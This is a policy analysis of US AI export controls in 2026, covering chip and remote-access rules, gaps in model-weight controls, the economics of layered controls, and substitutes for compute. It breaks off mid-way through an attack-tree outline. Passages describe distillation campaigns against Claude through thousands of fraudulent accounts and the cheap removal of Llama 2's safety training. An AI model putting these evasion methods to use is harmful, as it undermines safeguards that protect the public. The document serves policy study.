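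The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement became mandatory in practice. On June 26, while Anthropic's public model was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners known to the government. OpenAI said it had planned a wider launch but limited the release at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank concludes that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just shown what it can do to a company that refuses.

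This account of how the companies probably understood their position is persuasive, but it rests largely on two companies' experiences in one summer. Just Security, however, observed that the executive order cited no statute that would support a permit system, and expected courts to block one quickly. A company might therefore win a lawsuit against a mandatory permit, but its new model could lose much of its commercial lead in the meantime.

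The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

### Remote access: the November 2026 rule

The 2009 and 2014 opinions had also left Chinese companies free to rent chips in foreign data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19.

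The rule avoids the dispute over remote access by regulating the chips that make such access possible. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to such a company's subsidiary. BIS reviews license applications case by case. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule materially narrows the old position on cloud computing but doesn't entirely overturn it.

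"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. A cluster of that size running at 40 percent of peak speed would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a leading model, but a weaker obstacle to running one, which takes far fewer chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the limit applies across several sites. Data centers count as one if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator has two sites that each provide 400 H100s to a Chinese customer, each site is under the limit on its own, but linking them in this way puts the operator over it, with a combined 800.

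A change of customers can also trigger the rule. If a data center in Norway buys chips for European clients and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the operator needs a license even though the chips stay in Norway. Operators that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

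The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers or social media users. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can run a recommender system and later train a language model, so the exemption depends on operators knowing what their customers are running.

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. The exemption does not cover the remote access control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a license but cannot freely rent a large cluster to a Chinese customer.

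In the same document BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the control on model weights.

### What was in force in December 2026

The table combines the new measures with the older controls that remain.

| Target | US control | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sent to China | License; case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Use after delivery is hard to verify |
| Chips sent elsewhere | License for Chinese-owned buyers, previously controlled countries and the five added ones | No general license or cap for most allies |
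| Chips rented abroad | License above 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese and other embargoed-country customers | Smaller rentals; recommender systems |
| Model weights | No dedicated control | Export of closed models' weights |
| Access to models | Voluntary framework; another letter is possible | No public criteria |
| Algorithms and data | No dedicated AI control | Nearly everything |
| People | Deemed export rule; limits on US persons supporting Chinese chipmaking | AI researchers' own knowledge |

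The US measures form a multi-lever regime only in a loose sense. Chips remain the only input to AI that the United States controls in a sustained way, and the November rule strengthened that control. The government has shown that it can also control finished models, but it has no standing rule for them. The measures also do not clearly serve one purpose. The chip rules are meant to preserve an American lead over China, whereas the June letter responded to a hacking risk that might have come from anyone.

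The largest gap in these measures is model weights. A data center in Singapore needs a US license to obtain advanced chips if it is locally owned or if it will rent a large cluster to a Chinese company. But no entry on the control list requires an American developer to get a license before sending the weights of its best closed model to that data center. General restrictions on dealing with blacklisted companies and foreign military intelligence can still apply, depending on the recipient.

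Security conditions have also become patchy. Under the Diffusion Rule, the hypothetical Warsaw company would have had to meet such conditions to get 100,000 chips. It can now generally buy them without a license, provided that it does not rent too many of them to Chinese customers. This spares the company a lot of paperwork, but it also means BIS has no approval to attach security conditions to.

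Remote access to chips inside the United States is another gap. The November rule applies to chips that go to overseas data centers, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over foreign remote access to controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown.

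Two other House bills deal with dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require leading developers to be able to slow or shut down their models in an emergency, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require them to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to Commerce within seven days, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the first bill. Neither would restore a license requirement for weights. The November rule may change, since BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main points in dispute.

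## When a second lever adds to the first

A second lever slows a rival only if it takes away something the rival still needs after the first. The same test applies to new rules meant to fill gaps in US controls at the end of 2026, such as the lack of a rule covering model weights or algorithms. Advocates of layered controls and advocates of concentrating on compute disagree partly because they are thinking of different rivals and different ways around the controls.

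### The argument for layers

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons not to rely on chip controls. Demand for chips is growing so fast that officials struggle to enforce the controls, and smugglers allegedly use Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets. Developers are also getting more out of the chips they have. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive open-weight model far more cheaply than its US rivals, partly through better memory management and synthetic data. And countries benefit from AI by using it across the economy, often with smaller models that do not need the best chips.

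The London think tank concludes that adversaries will get around any single point of control. It suggests that the United States and its partners combine limits on the compute used for training, restrictions on who can query models and at what scale, and checks on who accesses leading systems through the cloud. It argues that getting around all three is much harder than getting around one or two.

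The reasons are sound, but they do not justify choosing these three layers in particular. None of the three restricts algorithms, although Chatham House considers algorithmic progress a more critical problem for long-term policy than smuggling. A Chinese laboratory that trains an efficient model on its own chips needs no American cloud account or American model, so the controls would barely constrain it. Chatham House also makes its proposal conditional on allies acting together, because users will otherwise exploit the gaps between national rules.

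In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their layers on the different ways someone could get a dangerous capability. They start with compute because it largely determines what a model can do (they cite a correlation of over 95 percent with benchmark performance) and because officials can track chips. "Compute security" means knowing where the chips are and stopping smuggling. Someone who cannot train a model may still steal one, or download one leaked by an employee who believes in unrestricted access, so "information security" protects weights and research ideas. Someone with neither chips nor weights can still ask a public chatbot for help with a pathogen, so "AI security" adds refusal training, filters and identity checks.

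This argument is stronger because each layer covers a gap that the others leave, but it has a narrower target. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep these capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states. They consider it implausible to secure information against a superpower. Doing so could take years of extreme focus, and American companies would lose much of their foreign talent. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of these companies. Against China they rely on deterrence, in which each side can sabotage the other's most threatening AI projects. Anyone who borrows their layers for a policy toward China has to argue, against them, that information can be secured from a superpower.

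### The argument for concentrating on compute

Sastry and colleagues made the classic case for controlling compute in 2024. They argued that chips are easier to detect, withhold and count than any other input, as described earlier, and that compute matters greatly for leading models. Developers have reliably improved their models by using more compute, and researchers with more of it can test more ideas, so a chip control also slows the growth of know-how to some extent. Compute can also help to enforce other rules. A regulator could require a developer to submit audit results before getting access to a large cluster.

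They also anticipated the objection that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires. They replied that a developer with more chips can use the same algorithms and stay ahead, as long as adding compute keeps improving results. This is a good answer for a government that wants to preserve a lead, but a poor one for a government that wants to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, because that capability requires less compute every year.

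Better drafting would only partly fix the weaknesses of the other levers. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that algorithms, training data and models almost always cross borders as intangible transfers, which export authorities rarely see. Proving a violation may take an audit with digital forensics. Most basic algorithms have too many uses to count as technology "required" for a controlled item. Some researchers may not realize they are exporters.

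An essay in Lawfare is skeptical of both levers. It calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template" for controls on models, because the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed while the chip controls were in force. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. But usage depends on price as well as capability, and the narrowing does not show how much smaller the gap would have been without the controls.

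Putting compute first also leaves room for other controls. Sastry and colleagues concede that chip controls cannot reliably reach small specialized models such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. They also describe how researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, Meta's open-weight model.

### Two controls on joint inputs

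To see when the second control matters, suppose that a country's AI output depends on compute, C, and know-how, A, which covers algorithms and the people who understand them. Without controls, both inputs and output equal 1. A strict chip control cuts C to 0.25, and a looser control on know-how cuts A to 0.64. These numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of any real control. The table gives the remaining output under three assumptions about how the inputs combine.

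| How the inputs combine | Chip control alone | Know-how control alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (the smaller of C and A) | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Square root of C × A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Simple average of C and A | 0.625 | 0.82 | 0.445 |

With fixed proportions, the country needs both inputs. The chip control has already reduced output to 0.25 and left much of the know-how idle, so removing some of that know-how doesn't reduce output further. With the square root, the know-how control reduces output by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8 without the chip control and from 0.5 to 0.4 with it. With the average, one input can substitute for the other. The know-how control reduces output by 18 percent by itself but by 29 percent after the chip control, because the country is then relying on know-how to make up for missing chips.

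Two levers are complementary, in the exact sense, if the second removes a larger share of output when the first is already in place than it would alone. Since output starts at 1, this means that output under both controls is less than the product of the outputs under each alone. The average meets this condition (0.445 is less than 0.625 × 0.82, or about 0.51), the square root gives equality, and fixed proportions fail it (0.25 is more than 0.25 × 0.64, or 0.16).

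What separates these cases is the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily one input can replace another while output stays the same. It is 0 for fixed proportions, 1 for the square root and infinite for the average. In proportional terms, the two controls reinforce each other only when it exceeds 1. For any smooth function f in which doubling both inputs doubles output, the elasticity is

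σ = (f_C × f_A) / (f × f_CA)

Here f_C and f_A are the extra output from a little more compute and a little more know-how, respectively, and f_CA measures how much the value of extra know-how rises with compute. If each input is worth little without the other, f_CA is large and σ is small. A government that has taken away one input then gains little by taking away the other.

Controls are complementary when the inputs they limit can easily replace each other. Controls on inputs that producers need together overlap, even though economists call those inputs complements. This changes the implication of Chatham House's point about DeepSeek. If the company really did replace chips with know-how, that is evidence for a control on know-how, which the think tank's three layers leave out.

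The elasticity is still uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it for AI research at about 2.6 under one specification and about 0 under another, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves open the possibility that compute for experiments strongly complements research labor. Even if the elasticity is high, the second control adds less than it seems to. With the simple average, the know-how control reduces output by 0.18 whether or not the chip control exists. That reduction is a larger share of output when the chip control is in place only because output is already lower.

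If both inputs are indispensable, the stricter control alone limits output, and the other is a backup in case it fails. Suppose smugglers bring C back up to 0.9. With fixed proportions, output recovers to 0.9 if the chip control was the only one, but only to 0.64 if the know-how control still holds. Whether that protection is worthwhile depends on how likely the chip control is to fail. The know-how control would also matter more if it became the stricter one. Cutting A to 0.2 would lower output below what the chip control achieves, making the chip control the backup.

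### Two routes to the same model

The result is very different when a rival needs only one of two things. If the same numbers describe separate routes to a leading model, training one and stealing one, output is the larger of the two. A chip control that cuts the training route to 0.25 leaves output at 1, because the rival steals a model. Security measures that cut the theft route to 0.64 also leave output at 1, because the rival trains a model. Together they reduce output to 0.64, so an official who tested each control alone would be wrong to conclude that both were useless.

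Stolen weights are the main real example. A report on protecting weights by the research organization RAND (2024) describes them as the "culmination" of everything that goes into an advanced model. Reproducing the weights requires the training compute, the data and the algorithmic improvements. A thief gets the benefit of the developer's spending on all of these, and needs only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, and less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) with it.

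Stolen model weights create a problem that controls on nuclear materials never quite faced. Sastry and colleagues explain that information about weapon design is often not enough to build a bomb, because the builder still needs the fissile material. The equivalent obstacle for AI is training, which a thief who has the weights can skip.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* applies this reasoning to China. It credits chip controls with helping to sustain America's lead, but argues that the lead depends on protecting unreleased models from theft and sabotage. On this view, tightening chip controls makes theft more attractive. The form of the second control also matters. The Diffusion Rule's data center standards would have made theft harder, but its license requirement for weights would have constrained only people who seek permission,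 not thieves.

Closing two routes achieves less if a third stays open. If the rival can download an open-weight model that performs at 0.8, the two controls reduce output only to 0.8, and tightening either further achieves nothing. Distillation can have the same effect without any theft.

Theft is not a complete substitute for chips, however, because a stolen model still needs chips to run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that under most plausible versions of a treaty limiting AI research, anyone who wanted to automate the forbidden research would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Theft can replace training as a way to get a model, but using the model takes both weights and chips. A thief with a few dozen chips might run a copy or two, but could not run thousands of copies as researchers or serve a whole country. Chip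 controls therefore keep some of their value after a theft, even though output returns to 1 in the example.

### Time, adaptation and cost

The example describes a single moment, but the best reason to add a control on know-how may be that AI can keep improving over time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those above 10^22 and restrict research into better algorithms. They argue that if a treaty limited only compute or only algorithms, AI could still improve through the other.

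One estimate is that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, few enough that anyone could train it without approval. Barnett (2026) reports in *The Closing Window* that estimates of the annual fall range from threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, the same change would take about 14 months. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

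So a second lever can be worth having even when both inputs are indispensable, because it keeps the first from losing its effectiveness. But this argument assumes a treaty under which each power restricts its own researchers and lets the other verify compliance, for instance through interviews. The United States cannot forbid research in Beijing, so a one-sided regime would gain much less from restricting researchers. Barnett also warns that AI systems able to do AI research would make limits on human researchers far less effective. Stolen weights could then defeat the controls on both know-how and chips.

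Rivals also adapt. Suppose that losing chips pushes a country to improve its know-how from 1 to 1.44. With the square root, output under the chip control is then 0.6 instead of 0.5. Sastry and colleagues expect this extra push to be modest, because every developer already has strong reasons to economize on compute, and a country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Losing chips could therefore raise or lower the country's know-how overall.

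The example also assumes that neither control harms the country that imposes it, but the second may. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that removing Chinese researchers from American laboratories to protect secrets would drive them abroad. If many of them went to work in China, the control meant to cut A to 0.64 could raise it above 1.

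## Replacing a restricted input with another

Substitution means producing the same output with less of the restricted input and more of another. Getting chips from another source is not substitution. Suppose US rules stop a Chinese laboratory from buying 10,000 H100s. If it rents 10,000 H100s in a foreign data center, it trains its planned model with the same amount of compute. If it trains an equally good model on 2,500 H100s, using a method four times as efficient, it has replaced 7,500 chips with know-how.

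The two responses call for different remedies. Renting, like smuggling, evades the chip control, and a government can try to stop it by extending that control, as the November 2026 rule on remote access does. The efficient method doesn't evade the control, because the laboratory is still short of chips. Only a control on something other than chips could have kept the laboratory from getting the method.

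### Better algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then separated the contribution of compute from that of better methods, assuming that capability C depends on training compute F as follows:

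C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with a proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k uses three families of Meta's Llama models, because the training recipe stayed the same within each family while the scale changed. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

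At that rate, a developer with a quarter of the chips it wanted could train its planned model about nine months late. This estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold annual fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, while the full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. The nine-month delay is also measured against a fixed target, and a leader with more chips will have advanced further by then.

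Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed modern innovations from a small model, one by one and in combination, and found that all the tested changes combined accounted for less than a tenfold saving.

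Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text, both of which help mostly in large training runs. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones. The extrapolation is very long, however, since their largest transformer had only 29 million weights.

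If they are right, know-how is a poorer replacement for chips than the sixfold figure suggests. The conventional model of capability multiplies algorithm quality by training compute, C = A × T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which algorithms too advanced for the available compute add nothing. With A and T both at 4, capability is 16 in either model. Cutting compute to 1 lowers capability to 4 in the conventional model and to 1 in the extreme one, where better algorithms could not restore any of the loss.

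China's leading laboratories are probably much closer to the conventional case. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a milder illustration with made-up numbers. One technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. If the benefit rises steadily in between, a developer with a quarter of the larger run's compute, or 2.5 × 10^24 operations, still gets about a 3.4-fold improvement. Dependence on scale would therefore be a severe disadvantage for a university but a modest one for a laboratory within a factor of four of the leader.

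Past algorithmic progress may also be a poor guide to what a developer short of chips could find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that algorithms may have worked best at large scale because developers were building ever larger clusters. Researchers who expected no such clusters would have looked for methods that work at small scale, and nobody knows how many of those remain to be found.

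### Kaplan's account of Anthropic

The best recent evidence from inside a leading laboratory is the article in which Kaplan disclosed how little compute most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, but also that compute was "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a single training run can stay fairly small while the company uses a lot of compute on experiments to learn how to do the run well. Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without any one run exceeding 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives scores, would still take enormous amounts of compute.

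Some of Kaplan's figures show how much the later stages of training contribute. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at predicting text than any of them but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning had more than made up for the weaker starting models of o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning also uses chips, so these figures don't show how much compute OpenAI saved overall.

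The largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 operations, according to a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion. Anthropic has improved its algorithms, but it is plainly also using more chips. Its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, from the research group Epoch AI. That total overstates what research needs, because much of any AI company's compute serves customers.

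A laboratory can shrink its final training run, but the thousands of experiments that come before it are harder to do without. A limit on a country's total stock of chips therefore keeps more of its effect than a threshold for single training runs.

### More researchers in place of experiments

Researchers come up with the ideas and chips test them. If more or better researchers could make up for fewer tests, a country with many engineers and few chips could go on inventing at close to full speed. The conflicting elasticities of about 2.6 and 0 mentioned earlier come from an attempt to measure this, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

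Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The companies were OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. For each observation they estimated the number of staff, their average pay, the price of compute and the amount of compute the company used. A company that wants its research done as cheaply as possible will shift toward whichever input gets cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how well one input replaces the other:

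ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

In the first specification, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research compute and staff is 2.58. When wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. Companies readily shifted toward compute as it got cheaper, so the two inputs look like good substitutes.

The second specification counts experiments instead of arithmetic operations, because a leading laboratory needs to know whether an idea works in models about as large as its next one. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, and by more than wages did. Companies nevertheless devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, so they evidently could not replace it with labor. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

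So the same behavior supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether a given amount of research compute stays as useful when models grow. Assuming that it becomes less useful is more realistic for a laboratory trying to build the world's best model. A laboratory content to stay somewhat behind could run smaller experiments for its smaller models, though it would miss techniques whose benefits appear only at larger scale.

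Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This weakens the second specification most, because a fixed ratio means the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first specification is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the value of 1 at which controls on the two inputs stop reinforcing each other.

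Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula between these extremes, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under this formula, a laboratory that loses three quarters of its research compute progresses at about 54 percent of its former speed and would need 3.1 times as much research labor to regain full speed. China may be able to produce that many engineers over a decade, but no laboratory can quickly triple its supply of people who are good at this work.

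A country could use AI researchers instead of human ones, but AI researchers run on chips. METR, an independent evaluator, attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. By either estimate, the more of the research AI does, the less a country can use labor to make up for a shortage of chips.

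### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many prompts, keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker "student" model on them. The answers may be solutions, worked reasoning, code or grades for another model's attempts. The student gains part of the capability that the teacher acquired in training, so its developer benefits from chips that another developer bought.

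Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because the answer to one expensive query can be used for training many times.

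In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this covertly and on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies concentrated on what Claude did best, including coding, using software tools and long tasks. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting material. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

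DeepSeek, the company most often cited as proof that chip controls fail, made less than 1 percent of these exchanges. That share may understate how much it gained, because some of its prompts had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and a good grader can be far more useful than the same number of copied answers. Anthropic also would not have seen anything DeepSeek took from other companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs.

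Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because extracting answers at scale and training on them takes advanced chips. It has an interest in the argument, since it sells the models being distilled and has long supported the controls. Its technical point is correct but incomplete. A distiller still has to train a student model, and Reuters likewise reports that distillation can neither reproduce everything a leading model can do nor remove the need for advanced computing. But distillation can help a country with too few chips get more capability from each one.

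In September 2026, three US security agencies took up the accusation, naming six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Commerce Department officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The defense has some merit, since distillation is legal and common, and Anthropic itself notes that AI companies routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions. But OpenAI and Anthropic object to competitors using their models this way, which their terms of service restrict.

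Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's figures don't settle the dispute, because they give the number of exchanges and not how much the answers improved the Chinese models. The second view fits the rest of the evidence better, because distillation works on top of a capable base model, and a laboratory must have the skill and chips to produce one or start from somebody else's open weights.

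### Better data

Training data may account for more of "algorithmic" progress than the term implies. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. In training runs of 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues had put the literature's estimate for data selection at threefold or less, and considered it too uncertain to include. Part of the difference may arise because Patel and Han scored their models on test questions rather than on predicting text.

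If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. That is well below the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for leading models, as one would expect if large developers benefit more. No export control could have withheld this progress, because every recipe and dataset in the experiment was public.

Synthetic data, meaning examples that a model generates, can replace some human-written material. It works best where a computer can check the result. A model can attempt a million programming problems, run the code and keep the solutions that pass, without anyone writing an answer. Synthetic data is much less useful for teaching facts. A model that has never learned about a disease or a town's history can't generate reliable text about it, so synthetic data from a developer's own model improves existing skills more than it adds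 knowledge. Text from a stronger model can add knowledge, but training on it is distillation, which makes the developer's progress depend on that of the stronger model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Generating and checking synthetic data also uses chips, often a lot of them. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate partly because the compute for a model's final training run doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher model and generate its output. A developer that replaces scarce text with synthetic text may therefore make its chip shortage worse.

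### How DeepSeek adapted

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek describes the engineering it used to train V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's slowed-down H800s. The model has 671 billion weights, but a routing system activates only 37 billion of them for each token, which reduces the arithmetic required. DeepSeek did much of that arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. It also limited how many machines each token's data could travel to, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data so that the others could keep calculating.

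Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which the report prices at $5.6 million. The report says this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but many retellings left that out. Training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. This is a thirtieth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold.

If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted averaged 2,000 tokens each, the three companies together would have collected about 32 billion tokens for distillation, or 0.2 percent of what V3 trained on. Distilled answers used in the later stages of training can shape how a model reasons and behaves, but they could not have replaced the initial training, for which DeepSeek needed its own chips and methods.

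Even with these methods, DeepSeek, one of the most efficient laboratories in China, still needed more compute. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, the company acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute, and said it planned to use more. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American laboratories with far more chips could adopt whatever was new in them.

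The controls don't explain all of this, since American companies also build models that activate only some of their weights. Scarcity probably made DeepSeek work harder on the links between chips, which US rules had weakened in the H800, but nobody knows what the same engineers would have done with unlimited H100s.

### Which substitutions a second lever could block

Distillation is the substitute most open to a second control, because the developer needs continuing access to a model that an American company runs. Companies can verify customers more strictly, look for coordinated use and share what they find, as Anthropic has begun to do. A government could require such checks of every provider, including resellers, so that a distiller turned away by one company could not simply move to another. Anthropic's experience suggests that these checks would have limits, since new accounts replaced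 the banned ones and a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 at once. Distillers also keep the answers they have already collected, and they can use China's own strong open-weight models as teachers. A realistic aim would be to keep distillers away from the newest models for some months. MiniMax changed targets quickly, which suggests that a delay of this length is valuable.

Secrecy can slow the copying of algorithms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes that the company trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, some of its methods have not spread, and better security would help keep them secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with large ones, says that such secrets could slow this considerably, but that the smaller developers still close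 in eventually as long as some progress is shared. Developers do share much of their progress. Google's laboratories published both of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues found most important, the transformer and the rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text.

A control on data could protect private collections, such as expert-written solutions that a company has paid for. It could do little to restrict public text, which anyone can gather and filter, or synthetic data that a Chinese laboratory makes with its own models.

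No American rule on weights, accounts or trade secrets can stop an engineer in Hangzhou from independently inventing a better way to route data between chips. But the engineer needs chips to test the idea, so chip controls probably slow invention in China more than any American control on knowledge could.

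## Defense in depth and the weakest link

Defense in depth means placing barriers one behind another on the same route so that an adversary has to pass all of them. But a rival that cannot get one input may have another route to the same capability, and when any one of several routes is enough, the least protected is the weakest link. Real regimes contain both structures, so the value of a new control depends on whether it adds a barrier to a route that other controls already obstruct or guards a route that they leave open. The same control can be very valuable in one structure and nearly worthless in the other.

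### Drawing the routes

Security engineers map these structures with attack trees. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) explains the method with a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top, and the alternatives go below it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so they form an OR node. If the attacker must complete several steps, those steps form an AND node. To overhear the combination, for instance, the attacker must listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud.

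Once every step has a cost, anyone can find the cheapest attack. An AND node costs the sum of its steps, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest alternative. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe now takes $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because an attacker can use threats for that amount instead.

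A simple tree for a rival that wants to use a leading AI model looks like this:

- Use a leading model at scale (AND)
  - Get a model (OR)
    - Train one: chips AND know-how AND data
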